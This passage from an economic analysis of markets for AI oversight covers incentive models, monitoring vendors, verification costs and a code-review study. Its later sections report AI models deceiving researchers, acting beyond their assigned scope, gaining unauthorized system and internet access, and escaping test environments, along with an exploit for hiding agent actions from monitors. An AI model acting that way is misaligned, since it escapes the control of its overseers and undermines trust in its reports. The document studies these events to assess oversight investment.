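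Patents also still have to be turned into products, and Dechezleprêtre and Hémous know of little research on whether that happens. An exception is a study by Newell, Jaffe and Stavins of home appliances offered for sale in the United States between 1958 and 1993. Improvements in air conditioners favoured features other than energy efficiency when energy was cheap in the 1960s, but favoured efficiency after the oil shocks of the 1970s.

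If AI research followed the schedule Popp found for energy, an incentive introduced in 2027 would have over half of its effect by 2032. AI research may respond faster, since a new monitoring method needs no factory and can be in use within weeks. But automation also advances quickly, and several generations of models could appear in the meantime, so new oversight tools could still arrive too late for the systems that prompted them.

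### Larger markets and new medicines

Fuel studies mainly test the price effect. The best-known evidence for the market size effect comes from medicines. A good new drug enlarges its own market, so simply comparing market size with innovation would mislead. Acemoglu and Linn (2004), in *Market Size in Innovation*, avoided this problem by using changes in the age of the American population. As a large generation ages, the drugs that older people take gain potential customers, whatever drug companies do.

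Acemoglu and Linn estimate that a 1% larger potential market leads to about 5% more new non-generic drugs. Dubois, De Mouzon and colleagues estimate a far smaller increase, about 0.25%, in *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation*. They counted only new chemical entities (drugs with a new active ingredient) and measured the market by what patients, insurers and governments would be willing to spend during the life of the patent. The difference in which drugs each study covers is unlikely to explain the whole gap, since Acemoglu and Linn also report a large effect on new molecular entities, a closely related category.

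If the market grows by 10%, the first estimate implies roughly 60% more new drugs and the second between 2% and 3% more. The larger figure is hard to reconcile with profit-seeking, at least as a general rule, because if 60% more drugs shared a market only 10% larger, the average drug would earn almost a third less. For AI oversight, it seems safer to assume that a larger market attracts more research but to plan for an effect closer to the lower estimate.

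Drug companies can also predict their market much better than makers of oversight tools, because everyone who will be 65 in twenty years is already alive. Demand for AI monitoring even five years from now depends on which systems exist by then, what the law requires, and whether AI developers build their own tools.

### Vaccines and the last stage of research

A government can enlarge a market deliberately. Finkelstein, in *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy*, studied American policies that aimed to get more people vaccinated with existing vaccines. Healthcare Economist's *Static and Dynamic Effects of Vaccine Policy on R&D* lists examples such as a 1991 recommendation to vaccinate all infants against hepatitis B and a 1993 decision to extend Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people. Both raised the expected sales of any better vaccine, though neither was a research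 policy. Finkelstein found that clinical trials of new vaccines for the affected diseases rose 2.5-fold.

An earlier working paper from the same research, *Health Policy and Technological Change*, estimates that vaccine makers invest an extra 5 to 6 cents for each extra dollar of annual revenue. At that rate, a rule that created $100 million a year in new sales of AI monitoring tools would bring in $5 million to $6 million for developing them. This is only a rough guide, because software companies might well reinvest more than vaccine makers do.

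Finkelstein judges the extra research socially wasteful for several diseases, though there was little of it. A company can profit by taking sales from a rival with a product that is hardly better, which benefits society little. In one case, however, the new research produced greater benefits than the additional vaccinations did. Requiring purchases of AI oversight tools could similarly produce a dozen near-identical monitoring products, or one that works much better than anything available now.

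A more worrying finding for oversight is that the response appeared in clinical trials, the last stage before sale, when companies test vaccines they have already developed. The working paper detected no increase in earlier laboratory testing or in patent filings, which would have indicated fundamentally new vaccines.

Dechezleprêtre and Hémous report that Johnstone, Haščič and Popp studied rich countries' energy policies and found that general requirements to use renewable power mainly increased research on wind, which was already close to competing with fossil fuels. Solar power was further from being competitive and needed its own subsidies.

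Rakuten already uses tools for finding personal data, so these tools, like wind power, are past the research stage. A general requirement to monitor AI systems would probably improve such tools first. Methods for supervising systems that outperform their supervisors are much further from market, and the vaccine evidence gives little reason to think that higher demand for today's tools would fund work on these methods.

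### Research that takes long to pay off

Companies might neglect research that takes a long time to pay off, even when its eventual market is large. The economists Eric Budish, Benjamin Roin and Heidi Williams conclude that private cancer research is skewed towards late-stage cancers. A company that tests a drug for advanced cancer can learn fairly soon whether patients live longer, but with early-stage cancer or prevention it may have to wait many years. A longer trial also leaves less time to sell the drug without competition, because companies usually file for a patent before trials begin.

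For AI oversight, the patent part of this argument matters less than the wait for a payoff, because companies in this field rely less on patents. Most of the value of scalable oversight will come from systems that do not exist yet, so a developer that needs revenue from its next model has reason to put off the work. The developer also can't be sure that a method will suit those later systems, or that a competitor won't have copied it by then.

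Budish, Roin and Williams consider a remedy already used in medicine. Regulators sometimes approve a drug based on a surrogate endpoint, an early sign such as the disappearance of cancer cells from the blood, so the company need not wait for survival data. Burns and colleagues took a similar approach when they had GPT-2 supervise GPT-4, with the weaker model standing in for human supervisors and the stronger one for a future system. If funders or regulators rewarded good results on such tests, developers could earn something now from long-term oversight research.

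The reward would be only as good as the test. Doctors can check whether an early sign predicts survival by following patients for long enough, and can stop relying on it if it doesn't, but nobody can check an oversight test against superhuman systems before those systems exist. Until then, a developer could collect the reward for a method that works on GPT-4 but would fail on the systems it was meant for.

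## What business customers pay for

A company that builds a product on someone else's AI model has a commercial reason to care about oversight, because it may lose customers or pay fines when the model misbehaves. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) uses a purely theoretical model to work out how much safety this motive would produce. In it, one provider sells access to a language model to several downstream firms that compete with each other for customers.

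Tsoy gives the example of a group of travel agencies that use a chatbot for customer service. The chatbot saves money, but it may give unqualified legal advice to a customer who asks about cancelling a booking, which hurts the agency's reputation. An agency can train the chatbot further on its own data or pay the provider to do more safety training.

### How much safety a firm wants

The provider first decides how much safety training to do. Each firm then bargains with the provider over an access fee, decides how much safety training to add, and chooses how much to produce. Everyone anticipates the later decisions, so the provider knows how its safety training will affect the fees it can charge.

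Tsoy measures safety training by the number of data points that go into it. Accidents become rarer as the data accumulates, but each extra point helps less than the one before. A firm's cost per unit of output is

cost per unit = a + b/(total safety data)^β

where a covers ordinary production and the accidents that no amount of data would prevent. The firm chooses its total safety data by weighing four things:

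- b is the cost, per unit of output, of preventable accidents when nobody has done any extra safety training. Higher fines raise it, and so does greater damage to the firm's reputation.
- β measures how quickly accidents fall as data accumulates. If β is 1, twice the data means half as many preventable accidents.
- A is the profit a firm loses for each dollar that its cost per unit rises.
- λ is the price of one more data point, including the training.

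With k data points, preventable accidents reduce the firm's profit by bA/k^β. One more point saves about βbA/k^(β + 1), and the firm keeps adding data until this saving equals the price, λ. Its target is therefore

k_m = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1 + β))

When β is 1, the target is the square root of bA/λ. Quadrupling the cost of accidents doubles the target, and halving the price of safety work raises it by about 41%.

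For example, suppose that preventable accidents would cost a firm $1 million without extra training, and that a data point costs $100. The firm aims for 100 points, which cost $10,000, and still loses $10,000 to preventable accidents. If new fines make every accident four times as expensive, the firm aims for 200 points and has half as many preventable accidents. If a subsidy halves the price of data instead, it aims for 141 points and has 29% fewer preventable accidents.

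Safety training may also be less effective than this. If β is 0.5, quadrupling the cost of accidents makes the firm want two and a half times as much data, but preventable accidents fall by only 37%. So a firm's spending on safety can be a poor measure of how safe its product is.

The provider's work counts toward the target, so the firm adds only what is missing. But the provider's data is less relevant to the firm's business than the firm's own data. Tsoy assumes that n points from the provider are worth n^ρ of the firm's, where ρ is between 0 and 1. If ρ is 0.5, 625 points from the provider are worth 25 of the firm's, and the firm in the example adds another 75 to reach its target of 100.

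### Why firms may do too much and the provider too little

Tsoy compares these choices with the ones that would maximize the combined profit of the provider and all the firms. By that standard, competing firms do too much safety training. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can take sales from its rivals. It counts those sales as a gain and ignores what the rivals lose.

The size of the effect depends on how similar the firms' products are, on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Under Tsoy's formulas, with five firms, β at 1 and a similarity of 0.5, each firm's target is 53% above the level that maximizes industry profit. At a similarity of 0.8, it is 91% above.

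A level that is too high for investors may not be too high for everyone, so Tsoy also calculates the best level when consumers' gains from the products are included. By this measure, the five firms are about 3% below the best level at a similarity of 0.5 and 9% above it at 0.8. The measure still leaves out the direct harm that accidents do to consumers.

Adding competitors also does not necessarily make products safer. If the number of firms rises from two to five in a market of the same size, with a similarity of 0.5, each firm's target falls by 17%, because each firm sells less and so gains less from reducing the cost of each sale.

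The provider's incentive to improve safety is weaker because bargaining gives it only part of the extra value a safer AI model creates. In the main version of the economic model, the provider pays nothing when an accident happens, so it gains from safety only because firms will pay more for a safer AI model.

If the provider has 100 customers like the firm in the example, pays the same $100 per data point, charges by subscription and gets half the gains from each deal, its most profitable choice is 625 points. Given what the firms do for themselves, industry profit would be highest at 2,500 points, which would be worth 50 of each firm's own. The extra points would cost the provider $187,500 but save the firms $250,000 in total. The firms would be better off jointly paying the provider for the extra training, but they bargain separately, and only after the provider has chosen its level of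 training.

Charging by use weakens the provider's incentive further. A fee on each use raises the firm's cost per sale, so the firm loses business to rivals and each dollar in fees reduces its profit by more than a dollar. The provider therefore can't collect as much as it could by subscription. With a product similarity of 0.5, it would supply only about 360 points.

As long as the firms make up for the provider's low investment, safety costs more but the final products are no less safe. But a provider with enough customers may do so much training that the firms add none, and the safety of every product then depends on the provider alone.

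### Standards, fines and subsidies

A minimum standard for the firms' products has no effect if it is below the level they already want. In the example, a requirement of 80 points would change nothing, while a requirement of 150 would make each firm add another 50 points. The provider would do at least as much as before.

A standard for the provider can save the industry money without making the final products safer. If the law required 2,500 points, the industry would save $62,500, but each firm would cut its own training and the products would be only as safe as before. They would become safer only if the law required more than 10,000 points, because the provider's work alone would then exceed the firms' target.

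In Tsoy's model, standards never reduce total safety investment, although a very strict one could lead firms to stop using AI or drive the provider out of the market. Tsoy notes that Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari found in 2025 that weak safety rules could backfire, using a model with only one downstream firm and a different formula for the cost of safety.

New fines increase safety investment by making accidents more expensive. They cost the government little but reduce profits, which might slow the adoption of AI. If a regulator only moves part of the firms' existing liability to the provider, however, the provider raises its fees to cover it and safety investment stays the same.

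Subsidies raise both safety investment and profits, but someone has to fund them. If firms are adding their own training, subsidizing them makes products safer, while a small subsidy to the provider mostly replaces work the firms would have done. If firms add no training, the subsidy has to go to the provider.

Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and considers only smaller errors that become predictably rarer with more data. The analysis also assumes that regulators enforce their rules perfectly, that all firms are alike, and that no firm gains enough of an advantage from AI to drive its rivals out of business. These assumptions fit travel agencies better than they fit an AI agent that can break into other companies' computers.

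Two other assumptions matter less. Tsoy writes about training data, but the results are similar for any spending that reduces accidents with diminishing returns, which could include spending on a monitor. Tsoy also argues informally that several providers would lower fees without changing safety investment, provided customers find it hard to switch.

### What vendors sell

Most companies that sell oversight tools promise to prevent the kind of accident in Tsoy's model, such as a wrong answer or a data leak. Their products differ in what the buyer gets.

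Some vendors sell tests of AI systems. Dreadnode attacks a customer's system before release, using more than 100 known methods, and ranks the weaknesses it finds by severity (The Vanguard USA, *CrowdStrike buys Fiddler, Dreadnode for reported $495M*, 2026). Promptfoo's tools show developers how different models respond to the same prompt (dpa-AFX, *OpenAI Acquires Cybersecurity Startup Promptfoo To Boost AI Agent Security*, 2026). Promptfoo said in a statement that a quarter of Fortune 500 companies use them (Infosecurity Magazine, *Cybersecurity M&A Round-Up*, 2026). Some of those companies may use only the free open-source versions. Respan (2026) sells tests that run automatically whenever a customer changes a prompt or a model.

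Monitoring gives the buyer a record of what its AI systems did, and sometimes a way to stop them. Fiddler logs agents' actions for compliance audits and flags made-up answers. George Kurtz, whose security company CrowdStrike is buying Fiddler, calls it "the flight recorder for every agent". White Circle checks a model's inputs and outputs against the customer's own rules and can block an agent from deleting files. Investors have also backed Raindrop (Metinko, 2026, *Raindrop raises $35 million to monitor agents*) and Asymptote Labs (AlleyWatch, 2026, *Asymptote Labs Raises $5.5M*). *ChatSee.ai Raises $6.5M led by True Ventures* (ChatSee, 2026) describes a product that looks for mistakes an agent keeps repeating.

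Other vendors sell security controls, which limit what AI systems and their users can do. WitnessAI offers companies one system to secure all their employees' and agents' interactions with AI, according to LA Times' *WitnessAI Raises $58M* (2026). Invariant Labs lets developers set rules for what an agent may do in each situation, according to Tech.eu's *Snyk acquires AI security pioneer Invariant Labs* (2025).

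Interpretability has attracted the largest single investment of the group, but not all of its buyers want oversight. In *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, Goodfire offers to debug and monitor customers' models, but also to help train them and extract scientific knowledge from them. Goodfire and its partner Prima Mente found a new class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's disease by studying a model trained on biological data. Revenue from such work can fund better interpretability methods even if the customer has no interest in supervising AI.

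| What the buyer gets | Company | Recent investment | Buyer of the company | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | Dreadnode | $14 million (2025) | CrowdStrike, reported $95 million (November 2026) | The Vanguard USA |
| Tests | Promptfoo | $18.4 million (2025) | OpenAI, price undisclosed (March 2026) | dpa-AFX |
| Tests | Respan | $5 million (March 2026) | – | Respan |
| Monitoring | Fiddler | $30 million (January 2026) | CrowdStrike, reported $400 million (November 2026) | The Vanguard USA |
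| Monitoring | Raindrop | $35 million (September 2026) | – | Metinko |
| Monitoring | White Circle | $11 million | – | White Circle |
| Monitoring | ChatSee | $6.5 million (June 2026) | – | ChatSee |
| Monitoring | Asymptote Labs | $5.5 million (October 2026) | – | AlleyWatch |
| Security controls | WitnessAI | $58 million (February 2026) | – | LA Times |
| Security controls | Invariant Labs | – | Snyk (June 2025) | Tech.eu |
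| Interpretability | Goodfire | $150 million (February 2026) | – | Goodfire |

Established security companies are buying many of the start-ups that specialize in securing AI agents. In February 2026 alone, Check Point, Proofpoint and Palo Alto Networks all announced such purchases, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybersecurity M&A Roundup* (2026) for that month. Customers will therefore often get oversight tools as part of a security package, which they buy to protect themselves.

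AI developers are buying companies too. OpenAI bought Promptfoo, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybersecurity M&A Roundup* (2026) for October reports that Anthropic agreed that month to acquire Opaque Systems, which uses hardware to protect sensitive data while AI systems work on it.

The label "AI security" can make the oversight market look bigger than it is. In November 2026 Palo Alto Networks agreed to pay $4.5 billion for Applied Compute, about nine times the reported price of Fiddler and Dreadnode together. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybersecurity M&A Roundup* (2026) for November calls Applied Compute an AI security firm, but the company's platform is for customizing and running open models, so Palo Alto Networks is mostly paying for a way to deploy AI.

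### How large the market is

The six investments in the table that date from January to September 2026 total about $285 million. Anthropic's revenue over the same nine months was $33.24 billion, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026), so the investments equal less than 1% of one AI provider's revenue.

This comparison is rough because the table covers only a sample of the market, and investment is money that a vendor hopes to turn into sales. Revenue would be a better measure, but vendors that publish anything about it tend to publish growth rates. Respan's revenue grew more than eightfold in 2025, and WitnessAI claims growth of over 500% in annual recurring revenue. Growth of 500% could take a company from $1 million to $6 million or from $10 million to $60 million.

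Some of Anthropic's revenue comes from people who use Claude for things other than paid work, but most comes from large customers. Those spending at least $100,000 a year provided 74% of revenue in the first half of 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Eyes $40 Trillion Market as Revenue Surges Ahead of IPO* (2026).

A more important problem is that sales of separate tools understate what customers pay for oversight, because part of the price of Claude covers Anthropic's own testing and safety training, just as the fees in Tsoy's model cover the provider's. These sales are still a fair guide to what an independent toolmaker can hope to earn.

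### When buyers can't judge quality

The firms in Tsoy's model know exactly how much safety training the provider has done. If they couldn't observe it, the provider couldn't charge more for it and would have no reason to do any. In the example with 100 customers, each firm would then have to do nearly all the training itself, and the industry would spend about $178,000 more to reach the same level of safety.

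A market for monitors could fail more completely. A company might expect to lose $100,000 a year to misbehaving agents. A good monitor would prevent 90% of that loss and cost $70,000 a year to supply, while a poor one would prevent 30% and cost $20,000. If the company could tell them apart, it would pay up to $90,000 a year for the good one.

Suppose a good monitor is worth $90,000 to a company and a poor one is worth $30,000. If the company can't tell them apart and thinks either kind is equally likely, it will pay at most $60,000 for any monitor. If that doesn't cover the cost of making a good monitor, its maker will stop selling it. Once buyers realize that only poor monitors are left, they will pay no more than $30,000. The economist George Akerlof described this process in 1970, using the market for used cars.

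Buyers can judge an oversight tool more easily when the failures it is meant to catch are common. If a chatbot makes up answers every day, its owner can try two tools for a week each and see which works better. Tools meant to catch rare, serious failures are much harder to evaluate. If a company's agents do 10,000 tasks a month and attempt something dangerous once in every 100,000 tasks, the company will see about one attempt every ten months. It would take years to find out whether its monitor catches 90% of them or 30%.

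Customers seem to react to quality they notice in daily use. Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026, and Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, partly attributes this to a period when its models compared poorly with rivals' in practice. A company can lose sales within months if its model disappoints, but the maker of a poor monitor may keep its customers until the monitor misses something serious.

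An AI company may not know what its own product can do, unlike Akerlof's car dealers, who know which cars are bad. Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that some capabilities may remain undiscovered until after a model's release, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026). ChatSee similarly claims that agents that seem capable in testing often fail repeatedly in use, though it has an interest in saying so because it sells monitoring for deployed agents. Forcing sellers to disclose everything they know would therefore not fully solve this problem.

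### Tests and certificates

Buyers can compare monitors without waiting for real failures. A tester can plant 100 failures and count how many each monitor catches, which would easily separate a monitor that catches 90% from one that catches 30%. Buyers can also try a product before paying for it. AlleyWatch reports that a Wall Street trading firm came across Asymptote Labs while testing the start-up's open-source recording tool on its own machines.

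Expert buyers may be able to judge quality that ordinary customers can't. If security companies examine a start-up's technology before they buy it, the prospect of being acquired could encourage good engineering. CrowdStrike is reportedly paying four times the total Fiddler had raised from investors. But the price also reflects how many customers CrowdStrike expects to win, so it is only weak evidence that Fiddler's monitor works well.

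When a test uses planted failures, vendors can adjust their products to catch the ones they expect. A high score against Dreadnode's 100 or so known attacks would be weak evidence that a product would catch a new one. Buyers also need to trust the tester. Developers use Promptfoo's tools to compare models from several companies, including Anthropic and Google, but those tools will now belong to OpenAI, which competes with both.

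Certificates could spare each buyer the cost of running its own tests. Some vendors already advertise SOC 2 certification, which involves an outside auditor's report on how a company protects its customers' data. White Circle has it and also claims to comply with HIPAA, the American health privacy law. Goodfire announced its certification in May 2026. A hospital can use a SOC 2 report to judge whether a vendor will protect patient records, but not whether the vendor's monitor will catch a dangerous agent.

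These certificates suggest that vendors will accept outside checks when doing so helps them sell. A check that measured oversight itself might report how many planted failures a monitor caught in a system like the buyer's, where the vendor didn't know the failures in advance. There is little evidence yet on whether customers would pay more for a monitor that did well.

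## When checking AI work becomes the scarce input

A company that has found a good monitor still has to decide how much of its AI's work to check, and how much of the checking to leave to people. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that checking will limit what companies gain from AI, because the cost of producing work is falling much faster than the cost of finding out whether it is any good. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most kinds of mental work.)

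### The cost of doing and the cost of checking

Catalini and colleagues give every task two costs. The first is what it costs to have an AI agent do the task:

cost to automate = complexity of the task / (computing power × knowledge)

Complexity is roughly how much someone would have to measure to do the task well. Knowledge includes published work and a company's private data. Doubling either computing power or knowledge halves the cost.

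The second is what it costs a person to check the result:

cost to verify = expert's wage × time before errors show / expert's experience

If a program won't run, the error shows within milliseconds, but a bad investment in a start-up may not become apparent for years. The delay is expensive even if an expert spends only an hour on the check, because whoever approves the work is responsible for it until the outcome is known. Experienced experts lower this cost because they can foresee problems, but they also charge more. If someone with twice the experience charges 2.8 times as much, the check costs about 40% more.

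A company will automate a task if the agent costs less than a person's wage. It will check the result if checking costs less than its verification budget, the most it is willing to pay. The verifiable share is the share of tasks that meet both conditions. The measurability gap is the share of tasks that agents can do cheaply enough minus the share that people can afford to check.

Suppose that, out of 100 tasks, agents can do 60, people can afford to check 50, and 35 are in both groups. The verifiable share is 35%, and the gap between what agents can do and what people can afford to check is 10 percentage points. But agents can do 25 tasks that nobody can afford to check. The gap understates this number because it subtracts the 15 tasks that people can afford to check but agents can't do. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge the problem and treat tasks like these 25 as the real source of risk.

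They expect the gap to widen because more computing power makes automation cheaper, while checking may become more expensive as agents take over the tasks that give people experience. In the simplified version of their economic model, experience settles at a level proportional to the time people spend on hands-on work and simulated practice. If that time halves, so does experience, and at unchanged wages every check costs twice as much. Experts' corrections also become training data that helps agents take over more of the experts' work.

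### Why a firm may skip the check

Suppose a person would do a task for $100 and an agent would do it for $5. Checking the agent's work costs $60, but the firm will pay at most $40 for the check. The firm therefore refuses, even though the agent and the check together would cost $65, much less than the person.

The reason is that the firm has a third option, which is to use the agent without checking its work. Suppose mistakes in unchecked work cause an average loss of $80 per task, split equally between the firm and other people. For simplicity, assume a check catches every mistake and the person makes none. Unchecked work then costs the firm $45, with $5 for the agent and $40 in expected losses. Skipping the check saves the firm $20 and leaves other people $40 worse off.

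Now suppose a new tool halves the cost of checking to $30. Checked work costs the firm $35 plus the price of the tool, so the firm will buy the tool if it costs less than $10 per task. The tool would save the firm and everyone else $50 in total, but its maker can collect at most a fifth of that.

What the firm will pay depends on how much of the loss it bears:

| Firm's share of the $80 loss | Cheapest choice without the tool | Cheapest choice if the tool is free | Most the firm would pay for the tool |
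|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | No check, $25 | No check, $25 | $0 |
| 50% | No check, $45 | Check, $35 | $10 |
| 100% | Check, $65 | Check, $35 | $30 |

The firm has no use for the tool unless it bears more than 37.5% of the loss. If it bears more than 75%, it would check the work even without the tool and would buy the tool only to save money. A firm that bears 25% of the loss would start checking only if a tool cut the cost of checking by more than two thirds.

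The tool also has to work well. If a check using it caught only 70% of mistakes, a firm bearing half the loss would have to spend $30 to avoid $28 in losses, so it wouldn't check.

In Catalini and colleagues' model, a firm's verification budget grows with the share of the loss it bears and the number of agents it uses. The budget shrinks as agents become better aligned, because unchecked work then does less damage. They recommend making firms bear more of the loss, giving people simulated practice to replace lost experience, and building tools that make agents' behaviour easier to inspect. The first and third measures reinforce each other. In the example, the firm must bear 75% of the loss before it checks, but only 37.5% with the cheaper check.

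### Scarcity and competition

Catalini and colleagues make two predictions that seem to conflict. They predict that verification will be very profitable because it is scarce. Anyone can buy cheap AI work, so customers will pay extra for work they can trust, and the most successful firms will be those that can guarantee an agent's results and pay for its failures. They also predict that firms will gain a competitive advantage by skipping verification. If customers can't tell checked work from unchecked work, the careful firm in the example will struggle to survive because its costs are $65 and a careless rival's are $45.

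Catalini and colleagues expect companies to keep hiring experts to check AI work in healthcare, finance and defence, where failure is expensive for the company itself. They expect little checking where the harm is spread thinly over many people or takes years to appear. If they are right, companies that make oversight tools would find most of their customers in places like hospitals and banks.

Early AI adoption offers some support for the idea that ease of checking matters. Catalini and colleagues point out that the early successes were in chat, images and short pieces of code, which users could check in seconds. But these may also have been the tasks that AI did best.

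Catalini and colleagues' economic model combines human judgement with more measurable work at an elasticity of substitution of exactly one, the borderline between substitutes and complements. As agents make measurable work abundant, an hour of expert judgement becomes more expensive, but judgement's share of total spending stays the same. Under the theory of directed technical change, scarcity would then pull research neither towards checking nor away from it. Catalini and colleagues chose this elasticity for convenience and did not estimate it, so the model can't show which prediction is stronger.

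### Code review at one company

Software companies already have to ration the time programmers spend checking code. Programmers submit changes to a product's code as pull requests, and a colleague usually reads each one before it goes in. An AI agent can write a change in minutes, but the colleague still needs time to read it.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company whose technology chief told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in accepted pull requests per engineer. The study covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

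The company reached its target after ten months. By then total pull requests had risen to 3.1 times their early 2025 level, but the number of human reviewers had risen to only 1.5 times. The company filled the gap mostly with AI reviewers.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
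| An AI review | 19% | 84% |

Given these shares and the rise in volume, the number of pull requests that received a written human comment grew by about two thirds, while the number that no person reviewed grew roughly ninefold. Automation therefore increased human checking, but by much less than it increased the amount of code.

He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. After an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature. But these measures miss outages, code that will be hard to maintain, and faults that nobody has noticed yet. The study ended ten months after the mandate, so it would not find the worst errors if they take years to show.

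The company adopted automated checking when human attention ran short, which is encouraging for toolmakers. However, the study does not show whether the AI reviewers were any good, and the company adopted them to keep its own product working.

The company's AI bill also complicates the claim that automation keeps getting cheaper. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, rose from $42 to $856 per developer, and spending per pull request rose more than tenfold. Even then, each pull request cost only about $19 in AI spending, so a careful human review could easily cost more than the AI that wrote the code.

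This was one company with no limit on AI spending, so its experience may not be typical. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes similar pressure across many organizations and warns that tired reviewers may skim code or skip it. Some companies have stopped trying to keep up with reviews. The software company StrongDM, for example, instructs its agents that code "must not be reviewed by humans".

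### Whether people have to do the checking

Much of Catalini and colleagues' argument rests on the assumption that checking takes human time. This is partly a matter of definition, because once a check is routine enough to automate, as a software test is, they count it as ordinary work rather than verification. Human time will always limit whatever checking remains, but that could become quite a small amount. They also accept that some answers, such as mathematical proofs, are easy to check however hard they were to find.

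OpenAI's monitoring gives an idea of how little computing automated checks can require. In August 2026 the company extended a system of probes that check a model as it produces each piece of text. The probes pass suspicious cases to AI investigators, which alert staff to likely violations. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds 20% to the computing used by the activity it covers, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

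If the $5 agent's price is all computing cost, monitoring it this way would cost $1, compared with $60 for a human check. But it wouldn't replace the human check, because OpenAI's system looks for things like data theft and attempts to get around safeguards, and an agent can produce a completely wrong answer without doing either.

Catalini and colleagues also object that an AI checker may have learned from much the same data as the system it checks, in which case both will tend to miss the same mistakes. The firm then sees more of its work pass inspection and becomes confident for no good reason.

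Suppose an agent gets 10 of every 100 tasks wrong. A checker that misses one mistake in ten lets one bad result through, while an AI checker that shares the agent's blind spots might let six through. That is still better than the ten that would get through with no checker. The AI checker does harm when it replaces a better human one, or when the firm trusts it so much that it uses the agent more widely. If the firm doubles the number of tasks, 12 mistakes get through, more than before it had a checker.

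The evidence from 2026 is mixed. OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its own defences, and the agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape their restricted environments and reach the internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. In this case AI checking found faults that people had missed, and OpenAI says it then fixed them.

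However, The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and another AI safety organization, Redwood Research, found an exploit during a pilot review earlier in the year that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring. The AI assistants that helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in were also often wrong or overconfident.

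None of this measures how often an AI checker and an AI worker make the same mistake. Catalini and colleagues assume that the penalty for shared blind spots is large. A company could test the assumption by planting errors in AI-written work and comparing which ones human and AI reviewers miss. Until somebody does this on realistic work, the safest conclusion is that AI checks are cheap and useful against familiar faults, and that people are still needed to find what the checks miss.

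### What the 2026 pauses cost

AI developers are also customers for oversight. In 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic delayed valuable work because they could not control their systems well enough.

Anthropic began moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work in early April. In July it disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this access to a misconfigured test environment run by another company. According to Gizmodo, Anthropic said the security effort took priority over other work, "including research", where necessary.

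According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), Anthropic's product teams stopped developing new features, and some researchers who work on the first stage of training moved to safeguards and security. The company also paused some training environments while it installed real-time monitoring.

The Hugging Face break-in led OpenAI to pause reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. The largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer. OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Work on customer products continued, Fortune (2026) reported in August. In September, a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI again stopped training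 its most capable models, for 11 days.

The clearest case of a lost product is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved before release. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the model was supposed to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help, but in internal tests it tried to deceive researchers and did things outside its assigned tasks. OpenAI said it was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what kind of work it had done. Customers would notice both faults, so control was part of what OpenAI was selling, and more autonomy was worth little without it.

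The companies' financial losses are harder to estimate because neither has published a figure. Assuming an engineer costs $1 million a year, 150 engineers cost $150 million a year. That is less than half a percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, although the features they would have built could be worth far more. OpenAI could still sell GPT-6 Astra, so it lost only the extra revenue that a better version would have earned.

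These events show that poor control of AI can cost a developer money, but they are weaker evidence that the market rewards oversight research in general. Much of the new work was conventional security, such as isolating code and restricting network access. The companies were also facing political and legal pressure, so it is impossible to tell how much they did for commercial reasons. One of Anthropic's responses temporarily reduced oversight by suspending some outside evaluations of its models.

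Independent toolmakers may not have gained much either. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic built its own system to block a model that tries to escape its test environment. A developer that suddenly needs a monitor may prefer to build one itself, because an outside supplier would need access to the developer's most sensitive systems.

In August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) suggested that market pressure would partly determine how long such efforts lasted. It also quoted Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, who saw OpenAI's pause as a positive sign. She argued on X that pacing AI development means that developers give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, whether by choice or because they have to.

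Events since October partly support both Toner's optimism and Axios's caution. OpenAI resumed training on October 1 with internet access blocked, and says it has since patched every flaw METR and Redwood found in the safeguards on its production systems. METR and Redwood had not verified those fixes when they published their findings on October 22. On November 17 OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, less than two months after shelving the earlier version and days before Anthropic was due to list its shares. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that the new model beat the most powerful model in Anthropic's Fable line on a test of professional work, at a fraction of the cost.

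A tool that ended the September pause a week earlier would have given OpenAI another week of frontier training. Developers have an obvious reason to pay for tools like that, but much less reason to pay for one that finds a danger to outsiders that would never have interrupted training or delayed a sale.

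## Harm to others and competition between developers

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face gives some idea of who bears the costs of an AI accident.

### Who paid for the Hugging Face break-in

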